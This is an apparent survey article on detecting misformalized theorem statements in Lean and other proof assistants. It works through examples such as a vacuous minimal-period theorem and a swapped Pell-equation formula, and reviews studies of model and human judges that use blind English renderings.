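| Literal | Let W assign one of two letters to each integer, let n be a positive integer, and let N be a natural number greater than 2ⁿ. Suppose that W(z + N) = W(z) for all integers z. Suppose also that for every natural number N′ < N, 0 included, W(z + N′) ≠ W(z) for some integer z. Then there are n different nonempty ubiquitous words. |
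| Textbook | If a periodic two-letter word has minimal period N > 2ⁿ, then it has at least n nonempty ubiquitous words. |

The textbook rendering matches both the source and what the Lean code's author meant. A reader can find the problem in the literal rendering by trying N′ = 0. Since N is greater than 2, the last hypothesis applies to 0 and requires W(z + 0) ≠ W(z) for some z. No word satisfies that, so the theorem is vacuous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show how a prover can derive a contradiction from the hypotheses in a few lines and then conclude anything.

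Under the scoring rule, the formal statement has an added hypothesis, that 0 is not a period. No actual word satisfies this hypothesis, so the formal statement is vacuous. The source therefore implies it, but it doesn't apply to any actual word, so the score is 1. Changing the condition to 0 < N′ < N fixes the error.

The mistake depends on Mathlib's definition of `Function.Periodic`, which, unlike the usual mathematical definition, allows a period of 0. A translator who assumes the term has its usual meaning and writes "N′ is not a period of W" would hide the contradiction.

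A small example is a good test of a list of hypotheses. For n = 1, the word …aabaabaab… has minimal period 3, which is greater than 2¹, so it should satisfy every hypothesis. A reviewer checking the literal rendering against this word would have to check N′ = 0, 1 and 2, and would find the contradiction at the first value. Programs can also detect many contradictions of this kind.

### A wrong translation of a wrong source

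In a ProverBench problem, the source is wrong and so is the translation. The source claims that the general integer solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy is given by x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. The Lean version is:

```lean
theorem general_solution_quadratic_equation
    (x y : ℤ) (u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
    x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y →
      x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n := by
  sorry
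```

A literal rendering is "For all integers x, y and u and every natural number n, if x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, then x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ." A textbook rendering might be "The integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ."

Matching the literal rendering with the source gives three differences:

| | Source | Literal rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | u is y − 2x | u is any integer |
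| Domains | x and y are integers | The same, and n is a natural number |
| Hypotheses | x² + y² − 1 = 4xy | The same |
| Quantifiers | Each solution has its own n | The equation holds for every n |
| Conclusion | The formula gives the solutions, all of them and nothing else | Every solution satisfies the formula |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out the first difference, the unconstrained u. A reader can spot it in either rendering, because neither explains what u is. They do not mention the quantifier on n, which is an equally serious problem. For a fixed x and u, the left side of the formula is one number, so it can't equal (2 + √3)ⁿ for every n. The literal rendering includes "every natural number n", but the textbook rendering leaves the quantifier unclear, and a reader would naturally assume "for some n". The converse is missing from both renderings, though a casual reader of the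 textbook version might think it describes all the solutions.

The formal statement is false. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the equation, since 1 + 16 − 1 = 16 = 4 · 1 · 4. But with u = 0 and n = 1, the conclusion would be 1 = 2 + √3.

The scoring rule is awkward to apply here. Choosing u = y − 2x and any n turns the formal statement into the source's claim that every solution fits the formula. The formal statement is stronger than this claim, but only because it requires something impossible. It scores 1 because it omits the converse, that everything the formula produces is a solution. A judge who overlooked this omission would give it a 2 and pass a false statement.

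None of this reveals that the source is wrong too. To see that, substitute y = u + 2x into the equation:

x² + (u + 2x)² − 1 = 4x(u + 2x)

5x² + 4xu + u² − 1 = 4xu + 8x²

u² − 3x² = 1

This is a Pell equation, an equation of the form u² − dx² = 1 for a positive integer d that is not a square. Its solutions come from powers of 2 + √3, with u as the whole-number part and x as the coefficient of √3, so the formula should begin with u + x√3. The source has swapped u and x. For x = 1 and y = 4, u is 2, and 2 + √3 is the first power. The source's version would need 1 + 2√3 to be a power of 2 + √3, but it is about 4.46, which falls between the first power, about 3.73, and the second, about 13.93.

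Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the correction u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. That still isn't the general solution if n is a natural number, as in the Lean code. The pair x = −1, y = 0 also solves the original equation, and it gives u = 2 and 2 − √3, which is (2 + √3)⁻¹. The pair x = 0, y = −1 gives u = −1, which requires a minus sign in front of the power. A full correction is u + x√3 = ±(2 + √3)ⁿ for integers n. In Lean:

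```lean
theorem general_solution_corrected (x y : ℤ) :
    x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 - 1 = 4 * x * y ↔
      ∃ n : ℤ,
        (y - 2 * x : ℝ) + x * √3 = (2 + √3) ^ n ∨
        (y - 2 * x : ℝ) + x * √3 = -(2 + √3) ^ n := by
  sorry
```

A Lean version that reproduced the printed problem exactly would have passed every comparison, but no prover could have proved it. When a source looks doubtful, the reviewer should test it on a small case and then record any error in the source separately from any error in the translation. Otherwise, someone may change the Lean code to match a false statement.

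### The lost words "a possible"

Problem 6 of the 2003 AMC 12B begins with a geometric sequence whose second and fourth terms are 2 and 6. Contestants have to choose "a possible first term" from five options, and the right one is −2√3/3. The Lean statement in the original miniF2F is:

```lean
theorem amc12b_2003_p6 (a r : ℝ) (u : ℕ → ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ k, u k = a * r ^ k) (h₁ : u 1 = 2) (h₂ : u 3 = 6) :
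    u 0 = 2 / Real.sqrt 3 ∨ u 0 = -(2 / Real.sqrt 3) := by
  sorry
```

| Text | Statement |
|---|---|
| Source | The second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6. A possible first term is −2√3/3. |
| Literal | Let a and r be real numbers, and let u be a sequence with u(k) = arᵏ for every natural number k, 0 included. If u(1) = 2 and u(3) = 6, then u(0) is 2/√3 or −2/√3. |
| Textbook | If the second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6, then its first term is 2√3/3 or −2√3/3. |

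Both renderings give two values where the source gives one, and neither contains the word "possible". The difference is easier to see in the textbook version, because a reader of the literal version first has to work out that u(1) is the second term, since the numbering starts at 0, and that 2/√3 equals 2√3/3.

The two statements differ in meaning, even though both values come from the same short calculation. If ar = 2 and ar³ = 6, then r² = 3, so r is √3 or −√3 and a is 2/√3 or −2/√3. The source statement is that a certain sequence exists, and the formal statement is that every sequence of a certain kind has one of two first terms. Neither implies the other by a routine step, because the formal statement doesn't establish that any such sequence exists, and the source doesn't rule out other first terms. The score is 1, although both statements are true and about equally easy to prove.

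Changing the fourth term from 6 to −6 shows why the distinction matters. No real geometric sequence would fit, because r² would have to be −3. A formal statement of the same shape would then be vacuously true, so a prover could prove it with any first term in the conclusion, even though the source's question would have no answer.

A faithful version of the claim about −2√3/3 is short:

```lean
theorem possible_first_term :
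    ∃ a r : ℝ, a * r = 2 ∧ a * r ^ 3 = 6 ∧
      a = -(2 * √3 / 3) := by
  sorry
```

When Ospanov and colleagues gave the original English problem to OpenAI's o4-mini, the model wrote almost exactly this, with the redundant condition r ≠ 0. In their corrected version that stays close to the original format, they changed the English to match the Lean, so the task is now to prove that the first term is one of the two values. In the contest-format version, they kept the original question and stated in Lean that a suitable sequence exists for at least one of the five options.

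### Which errors each rendering exposes

A textbook rendering revealed the errors in the Axler and AMC problems but completely hid those in the Goldbach and minimal-period statements. The table sorts these errors, and some from earlier examples, by what a reviewer needs to see them. "Any rendering" means any accurate one, since a model that repairs the statement can hide every error in the table.

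| What exposes the error | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any rendering | Missing hypothesis | Axler's exercise without finite dimension |
| | Added hypothesis | The bound on a matrix in Butcher's Theorem 514A |
| | Restricted parameter | Theorems for n = 1 to 7 instead of for all n |
| | Missing part of the conclusion | The 1983 IMO inequality without the case of equality |
| | Variable without its definition | u in the Pell problem |
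| | "Every" in place of "a possible" | The first term of the geometric sequence |
| Only a literal rendering | Wrong quantifier on a variable that prose can leave vague | "For every n" in the Pell problem |
| | Wrong type of number | Natural numbers, 0 included, in Fermat's Last Theorem |
| | Contradictory hypotheses behind a familiar phrase | The minimal period, with 0 as a period |
| Knowledge of the library's conventions | Truncated subtraction | p + q − n = 0 in the Goldbach conjecture |
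| | Division that rounds down | 1/2 < n/9 in the natural numbers |
| | Function outside its usual domain | The cube root of a negative number |
| | Correct idiom that looks like an error | The extra argument of `PowerBounded` |
| Checking the source's mathematics | Error in the source itself | The swapped letters in the Pell problem |

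## Whether language models find more errors through renderings

Amster and colleagues ran the largest test of this question so far, and their judge was more accurate with a blind rendering than in a direct comparison. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and on Lean statements the judge missed more errors with the rendering. The researchers had planted the errors themselves. There is less evidence on errors that models make on their own, and it is more mixed.

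### A benchmark of planted errors

Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each containing a source statement and a formal statement. Most come from PutnamBench, which has the same competition problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq). The other 362 pairs are short textbook programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

To create misformalizations, the researchers altered statements they took to be correct. In all three proof assistants, they negated theorems and changed "for all" to "there is". In Lean, they also changed numbers and loosened or tightened inequalities. The Dafny collection already came with altered versions, including some where only the English description changed.

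A judge could do well on such a benchmark by noticing which statements look edited. So the researchers also made 1,029 edits that preserve the meaning, such as adding "and true", inserting a double negation, or swapping the two sides of an "if and only if". These rewritten statements count as faithful. Each Lean rewrite required a proof that it was equivalent to the original, and Dafny's verifier checked equivalence for the programs. The rewriting rules for Isabelle and Rocq are valid for every proposition, so each rule needed only one argument.

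| | Originals | Rewrites with the same meaning | Misformalized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 293 | 338 | 665 | 1,296 |
| Isabelle | 285 | 325 | 310 | 920 |
| Rocq | 185 | 248 | 223 | 656 |
| Dafny | 62 | 118 | 182 | 362 |

In the simplest method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the source and the code together and answered yes or no on whether they matched. The second method also gave it a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches. In the method being tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a rendering of the code without seeing the source, and Sonnet 4.6 compared the rendering with the source using the same list. The fair comparison is between the last two methods, because Sonnet 4.6 had the same list in both.

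These are the macro recalls, in percent:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct comparison with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind rendering, judge also sees the code | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind rendering only | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The blind rendering beat the better direct comparison by 4.2 to 6.0 points. The margins of error are around 2 points for the proof assistants and 3 for Dafny, but the comparison is more precise than these margins suggest because both methods judged the same statements. On Lean, the rendering corrected 148 of the direct comparison's wrong verdicts and introduced 91 new errors. On Isabelle, it corrected 128 and introduced 46.

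### Fewer false alarms, more missed errors

On Lean, defect recall fell from 95.9% in the direct comparison with the list to 88.4% with the rendering, so the judge missed about 50 more of the 665 misformalizations. Faithful recall, calculated from the macro figures, rose from about 70.5% to 87.4%, so the judge wrongly rejected about 107 fewer of the 631 faithful statements.

So with renderings, this judge found a smaller share of the errors on Lean. Defect recall also fell on Isabelle and Rocq, by at most 3.3 points, and rose only on Dafny, from 92.3% to 94.5%. Macro recall still rose on all four, because gains in faithful recall outweighed these losses.

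Renderings reduced false alarms on the untouched originals as well as on the artificial rewrites. Direct comparison accepted between 69.7% and 91.9% of the originals, depending on the language, and using renderings raised that to between 78.4% and 95.2%.

Showing the judge the code as well as the rendering lowered macro recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Amster and colleagues treat this variant as the weaker one, which it is by their main measure. But faithful recall fell by 9.9 to 12.0 points on the proof assistants. Macro recall averages faithful and defect recall, so it would have fallen further if defect recall had not risen. On Lean, defect recall must have been between 92% and 94%, compared with 88.4% when the judge saw only the rendering. A reviewer who worries more about missed errors than false alarms could reasonably prefer to show the judge both.

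### Which parts of the method matter

The judge that read renderings also had a more elaborate answer form, with fields for the type of mismatch. To test whether the form explained the gain, the researchers kept the form but gave the judge only the source and the code, without the rendering. Macro recall dropped to 82.0% on Lean, 81.9% on Isabelle, 77.5% on Rocq and 86.7% on Dafny. These scores are 2.8 to 6.0 points below the variant with both rendering and code, and also below the plain yes-or-no comparison with the list, so the form alone did not help.

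Another experiment let the translator see the source. Defect recall fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, but macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points because faithful recall stayed the same or rose. This would be expected if the translator's English drifts toward the source and hides where the formal statement differs from it. The result is the best evidence for the rule that the translator should not see the source.

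The list of harmless rewrites was a possible weakness in the design because it included the rules that had produced the benchmark's faithful rewrites. When the researchers removed some of those rules, macro recall changed by at most 0.8 points, so the list was not supplying the answers.

### Stronger judges gain less

Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges, again with renderings by Haiku 4.5. They used the variant in which the judge also sees the code. These are the macro recalls on Lean:

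| Judge | Direct comparison | With the list | Rendering and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

Without a rendering, DeepSeek did little better than a reviewer who accepts everything, and the rendering raised its score by 27 points. The rendering made almost no difference for Gemini, whose score with a rendering on all four languages was within a point of its score in the direct comparison with the list.

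Hiding the code from the judge helped Sonnet and might have helped Gemini too, but the published results don't include Gemini judging without the code. Gemini had little room to improve on Lean anyway. When Gemini wrote the renderings instead of Haiku, the scores changed by at most 1.1 points, so Haiku's English does not seem to have limited Gemini's performance.

Replacing Sonnet with Gemini as the judge raised scores more than adding a rendering did, except on Dafny. On Lean, Gemini scored 94.6% with direct comparison, while Sonnet scored 87.9% with its best method. The order was the same on Isabelle and Rocq. On Dafny, Sonnet with a rendering scored 93.1%, compared with 91.4% for Gemini's direct comparison, but Gemini with the list reached 95.6%.

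### Errors that models made on their own

Amster and colleagues cite one earlier comparison of the two methods, in which rendering did worse. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared each method's verdicts with human labels on Lean statements that models had written for problems from China's university entrance exam. DeepSeek-V3 did all the translating and judging. F1 combines precision P (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

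| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Rendering | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Yu and colleagues propose LeanScorer, which is also a direct comparison, but a model first lists the problem's conditions and conclusions, and a second call rates how well the code matches each one.

It is hard to tell what the F1 scores reported by Amster and colleagues measure, because they use "positive" in two ways. In one passage, they attribute the rendering's low recall to the many inconsistencies it missed, so a positive would be a misformalized statement. Later, they treat a false positive as a bad statement that the checker let through, so a positive would be a statement that the checker accepts.

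On the first reading, the rendering caught only half of the errors and the direct comparison caught all of them. On the second, the rendering caught more errors. For every 100 faithful statements in the sample, the direct comparison accepted all 100 along with 37 unfaithful ones, while the rendering accepted 50 along with about 4 unfaithful ones. The rendering's F1 is lower only because it rejected so many faithful statements. It would have had the higher macro recall if fewer than 40% of the statements in the sample were unfaithful. The paper doesn't give that share, though on this reading the figures imply at least 27%.

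The second reading fits better with the rest of the paper, which uses its checker as a filter that passes good statements on to a prover.

 

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FMC*, offer a clearer measurement, though without a direct comparison to set it against. DeepSeek-R1 translated competition problems into Lean and back into English, and three models judged whether the English matched the original problem. The published percentages fit a sample of 58 statements, 26 of them unfaithful:

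| Judge | Caught, of 26 unfaithful | Accepted, of 32 faithful | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19 | 24 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 30 | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 31 | 54% |

These models are old, and DeepSeek-R1 was describing its own Lean code, so its descriptions and the code likely share misunderstandings. Still, with the same method, one judge caught most of the errors and another caught almost none.

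Other projects checked only the statements that their filters accepted, so their defect recall is unknown. *Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used renderings to reduce 205,079 compiling statements to 57,231, and estimated from a sample of 95 that 93.5% of those kept were correct. Nobody counted how many of the roughly 148,000 rejected statements were faithful. *Herald* (2024) applied a similar filter to one model's translations of ProofNet exercises. Of the 72 translations that passed, 18 had major errors and 12 had minor ones. The model had up to 128 attempts at each exercise and the first to pass the filter counted, so the filter had many chances to accept a bad translation.

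*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tests direct comparison on natural errors, without renderings. An AI agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded the results, and a statement passed only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. Of the 198 statements that compiled, the models rejected 67. At least two of three human reviewers, who did not know the verdicts, judged 54 of those 67 unfaithful. An expert who checked 70 of the accepted statements found 3 errors.

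If the other accepted statements had errors at the same rate, the judges missed about 6 errors in total, and their defect recall and faithful recall were both about 91%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 3 errors, and the true defect recall could easily be anywhere from 78% to 96%. Two capable judges without renderings still did about as well here as Sonnet did with renderings on planted errors.

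Zhang and colleagues also ran LeanScorer on 59 statements from a different system. It agreed with the human majority on 45 of them, while the pair of judges did so on 54. The reviewers considered 11 of the 20 statements that LeanScorer rejected to be faithful. LeanScorer had come first in its developers' own test, so a checker can evidently do much worse on other material.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues got a much worse result for direct comparison. They asked models separately about six types of fault in each of 92 reliably labelled benchmark problems, for a total of 552 questions. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.24. These figures and its accuracy of 54.6% imply that it reported a fault about 320 times and was right about 77 times.

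That precision is measured by type of fault, so a real error that GPT-5.2 reported under the wrong type counted as a false alarm. The figure of 0.24 therefore understates how useful the reports would be to someone who only wants to know which statements need a second look. The model did best on wrong definitions, worst on errors in the source problem itself, and second worst on formalization errors, such as contradictory premises or a mistranslated goal.

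### Why planted errors may mislead

The studies by Amster and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues used different models, prompts and errors. The rendering may have done badly in *Mathesis* because the translator was weak, since a careless rendering gives even a good judge reasons to reject a faithful statement. A weak judge does not explain the result, because the weakest judges gained the most from renderings in the newer study.

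Prompts are another plausible cause. For the direct comparison in *Mathesis*, the model was given four criteria and told to reason step by step. In the newer study, models making direct comparisons had to answer yes or no and weren't told to reason step by step. The rendering check in *Mathesis* follows the one from *Lean Workbook*, under whose prompt two problems count as different "if any statement is different". *Mathesis* doesn't print its own prompt for this check, but wording that strict would explain why the check rejects half of the good statements. Amster and colleagues dropped a similar instruction to be strict from an earlier version of their tool.

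The type of error probably matters most when applying these results. A negated theorem or a changed number is explicit in the code, so any accurate rendering will include it. None of the four rules for planting errors in Lean removes a hypothesis, changes the type of a variable or introduces a totalized operation. Those mistakes are common in practice, and about a third of the fixes in *Formal Conjectures* correct errors that come from overlooking how Lean treats a type or an operation. In Isabelle and Rocq, simple negations make up 92% and 83% of the planted errors, so those two scores are very weak evidence about subtle errors.

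In one of the natural errors that Zhang and colleagues collected, the source claims that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version uses Mathlib's inverse, which returns the zero matrix for any matrix that has no inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of the three human reviewers each gave it 10 out of 10. A textbook rendering would repeat the source almost word for word, so a judge that saw only the rendering would have seen no discrepancy.

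A planted error also doesn't depend on the translator's habits, whereas a natural one may come from a misunderstanding of Lean that the translator shares.

The faithful half of the benchmark is also artificial, but here the bias could go the other way. Real authors choose unusual encodings that mean the same thing, rather than adding "and true" to a theorem as some planted rewrites do. For example, Gemini gave one statement about contractible spaces 5 out of 10, although every reviewer who scored it accepted it. Such an encoding may look ordinary in English, so renderings could prevent more false alarms on real statements than on the planted rewrites.

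The labels may also be wrong in places, because the benchmark counts every original PutnamBench statement as faithful. If some of those statements contain errors, as statements in the audited benchmarks do, a judge would have lost points for correctly flagging them.

### How many flags are right

Even if the recalls did carry over, the share of flags that are correct would depend on how many statements are unfaithful. In the random sample from *Formal Conjectures*, 14 of 100 statements were unfaithful. With the Lean recalls for the blind rendering, a judge would flag 0.884 × 14 ≈ 12 of these and 0.126 × 86 ≈ 11 of the 86 faithful statements, so about half of the flags would be false alarms. The direct comparison with the list would produce 13 correct flags and 25 false ones.

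In general, if a share e of the statements is unfaithful, the share of flags that are right is

e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)(1 − a)),

where d is defect recall and a is faithful recall. Here is what the two methods would do with 1,000 statements at different error rates:

| Unfaithful statements | Method | Correct flags | False flags | Missed errors | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
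| 400 (40%) | Rendering | 354 | 76 | 46 | 82% |
| | Direct, with the list | 384 | 177 | 16 | 68% |
| 140 (14%) | Rendering | 124 | 108 | 16 | 53% |
| | Direct, with the list | 134 | 254 | 6 | 35% |
| 10 (1%) | Rendering | 9 | 125 | 1 | 7% |
| | Direct, with the list | 10 | 292 | 0 | 3% |

At an error rate of 14%, using the rendering spares an expert about 145 false alarms per 1,000 statements but misses about 10 more errors. This is worthwhile when cleaning up a large collection with limited expert time, but not when checking the statement of a single important theorem, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to investigate and a missed error could invalidate the result. A reviewer checking such a theorem can run both methods and investigate a flag from either, which cannot lower defect recall.

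Zhang and colleagues' results fall at the low end of this table. They had two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, translate the same 227 textbook statements, and GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the translations that compiled. Opus 5.5 with access to Lean, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed those 54 and found translation errors in only 4. This review misses about one error in six, and Opus 5.5 was partly checking its own work. But Lean also proved nine pairs of translations equivalent that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, so GPT-5.2 was at least inconsistent. As models get better at writing formal statements, a growing share of the statements that an unchanged judge flags will be correct.

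## Whether human reviewers find more errors through renderings

No published experiment appears to have had people judge Lean or Isabelle statements with and without renderings, so all the evidence on human reviewers is indirect. Renderings helped most of the model judges that Amster and colleagues tested, but people may read them differently.

Two studies involved people working with Lean, but they addressed other questions. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and displays the Lean version of each step in English. The English is meant to let students confirm that the system formalized what they meant. The study of 23 participants examines how students use the feedback to revise their proofs. It does not compare how many mistranslations they notice with and without the English.

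In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) had seven Lean users formalize six problems each, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a fully correct formalization by about 30 percentage points. But the participants were writing formal statements and proofs, not reviewing someone else's.

### Programmers judging assertions

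The closest experiment is about Python. An *assertion* is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false, so an assertion about a function's return value is a small formal specification. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by language models. Participants saw a function, its description in English, an assertion and usually a comment explaining the assertion. They had to decide whether the assertion was correct, assuming the function was correct.

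The researchers used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. One function takes two lists and returns a sorted list of the elements they share, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion, where `ret` is the returned list, is:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares this with [1, 1] and fails. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

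Across all the functions, participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct and 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their macro recall was therefore about 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97.

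There were four kinds of comments, and some cases had no comment. The examples below are for the correct assertion for the same function. That assertion requires every returned element to be in both lists and the result to be sorted, with no duplicates.

| Comment | Example | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 94 s |
| Exact | Gives all the conditions | 115 s |
| Over-specified | Adds that each element appears exactly once in both lists | 110 s |
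| Under-specified | Leaves out that the result has no repeats | 112 s |
| Wrong | Adds that the result contains all the shared elements, and leaves out the sorting and the ban on repeats | 105 s |

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact, although participants spent about 20 seconds longer on cases with exact comments than on cases with none. The lack of improvement surprised the researchers, who had preregistered the opposite prediction. The result does not rule out a modest benefit, because the margin of error on a comparison between two types of comment is around 11 percentage points. About 720 judgments remained after exclusions, or roughly 144 for each type.

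Participants were less likely to judge a case correctly with an under-specified comment than with an exact one (odds ratio 0.58). They judged 54.3% of the cases with under-specified comments correctly, and the odds ratio would imply about 67% for exact comments. They were more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

The evidence for the drop in accuracy is only suggestive (p = 0.037, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The paper also reports no similar drop for comments that were wrong, which one would expect to do more harm. The increase in confidence has stronger support (p = 0.005). It is also more worrying for theorem review, because an under-specified comment corresponds to a rendering that omits a hypothesis or convention.

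### How the programmers reasoned

Kaufman and Murali then had ten other developers think aloud while judging five assertions each, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, the developer started from the English and then checked it against the code.

Many developers compared the assertion with the function clause by clause, which works well when a clause is missing. For example, one function returns true only if its three inputs are integers and one of them is the sum of the other two. Developers quickly noticed that an assertion about it left out the integer requirement. In the survey, at least three-quarters of participants had judged both assertions for this function correctly.

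Clause comparison works less well on the assertion about shared elements, where every phrase in the description seems to have a counterpart in the code. The error shows up only when someone tries a list with a repeated element. Developers used counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected an error and used the counterexample to confirm it. Reviewers who look for a counterexample only after noticing something odd will miss errors in assertions that look correct.

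Developers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 cases and were wrong in 7 of them. They made only 4 mistakes in the other 38.

These developers judged 39 of the 50 cases correctly, or 78%, while survey participants had averaged under 60% on the same assertions. The two groups are not really comparable, because there were only ten developers, and they had exact comments throughout and a researcher listening. Still, having to explain each judgment may help more than reading a comment.

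### What carries over to theorems

Reviewers of theorem statements probably also tend to accept a plausible specification, since nothing about this tendency seems specific to Python. The finding that comments don't help is harder to apply here, for three reasons.

Participants saw the comments alongside the code, so the experiment most resembles a review in which someone who reads Lean also gets a rendering. Because no participants saw only the English, the experiment cannot show whether hiding the code helps people, as it helped one of the model judges.

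All the participants could read Python, so they could judge the assertion without a comment, and they did about as well as with one. A mathematician who doesn't read Lean can only guess without a rendering, so even a mediocre one is an improvement.

The participants also had a working program to compare with, so they could test an assertion on an example by following the function's code to see what it returned. A reviewer of a theorem usually has only the source statement and has to work out the right answer independently, which makes counterexamples harder to find.

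This experiment also defined errors differently. An assertion counted as incorrect if it rejected some correct output, which makes it too strong, like Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros included. An assertion that was too weak, accepting wrong outputs as well as right ones, still counted as correct. The 49.0% is therefore not direct evidence about weak statements, which are the greater danger once a theorem has a proof.

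The experiment's one result on weakness comes from participants' ratings of how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the share of deliberately introduced bugs that each assertion caught. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that developers have an intuitive grasp of completeness, but with a correlation that low, the ratings are a poor guide to any particular assertion.

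### Formulas translated into English

Research on temporal logic comes closer to replacing code with prose. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers use it to specify robots and other machines. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for a robot in a simple game of capture the flag and asked them whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. Participants saw each specification as a formula, a decision tree, or English text with each condition on its own line, which is much like a literal rendering.

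The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Average accuracy was 45%. Participants chose from three possible answers, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed the robot to lose. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

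Participants had to work out the consequences of a specification on a map. This is harder than comparing two texts, and an English version of the specification does not do it for them. The result is therefore weak evidence against renderings, but it is a good reason not to rely on reviewers' own impressions of whether renderings help them.

Asking people to produce examples did not clearly help either. In a follow-up experiment with 55 participants, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) required some of them to draw a losing path before rejecting a specification, or three winning paths before accepting one. Those who got no feedback on their paths averaged 66%, those who got feedback averaged 67%, and a control group averaged 62%. The differences are not significant, but with around 15 people in each group, only a large effect would have been significant.

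Examples did help when a program chose them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested a tool that takes several candidate formalizations of a request and computes concrete cases on which they differ. The user accepts or rejects each case, and the tool eliminates the candidates that disagree with the user. A control group chose directly from the list of candidates. These are the shares of participants who got the right result on four problems about regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, with 50 people in each group:

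| Problem | Read the candidates | Judged examples, candidates visible | Judged examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

None of the 13 people in the control group who regularly used regular expressions got both the first and third problems right. Hiding the candidates made no significant difference on any problem.

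Prasad and colleagues also report that novices with the tool got 56% of temporal-logic problems right, compared with 43% and 44% for trained participants in two earlier studies. The comparison favors the novices because they chose among formulas, while the trained participants had to write their own.

The tool can't be applied directly to Lean, because it only works for languages in which a program can always decide whether two expressions are equivalent. But a reviewer can borrow the idea by having someone else, or a model, supply small cases to try. The participants in the earlier experiment had to think of their own examples, and people may not think of the revealing ones.

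Developers of translation tools often assume that an English explanation lets people review a formula. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable and found that none had tested this on people. More recently, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) had models explain each formula so that non-experts could check it. Its research questions cover the accuracy and consistency of the formulas, but not whether a non-expert can spot a wrong one. The same model also reads the requirement, writes the formula and explains it, so the explanations are not blind to the requirement.

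### Reviewers who read Lean and mathematicians who don't

People who read Lean disagree about which statements are faithful. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers independently judged 59 translations of textbook statements, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of them. When two reviewers agreed, the pair of model judges matched them at least 92.7% of the time, while the third reviewer matched them as little as 80.0% of the time in one case. A single expert's verdict is therefore an unreliable standard for evaluating other judges.

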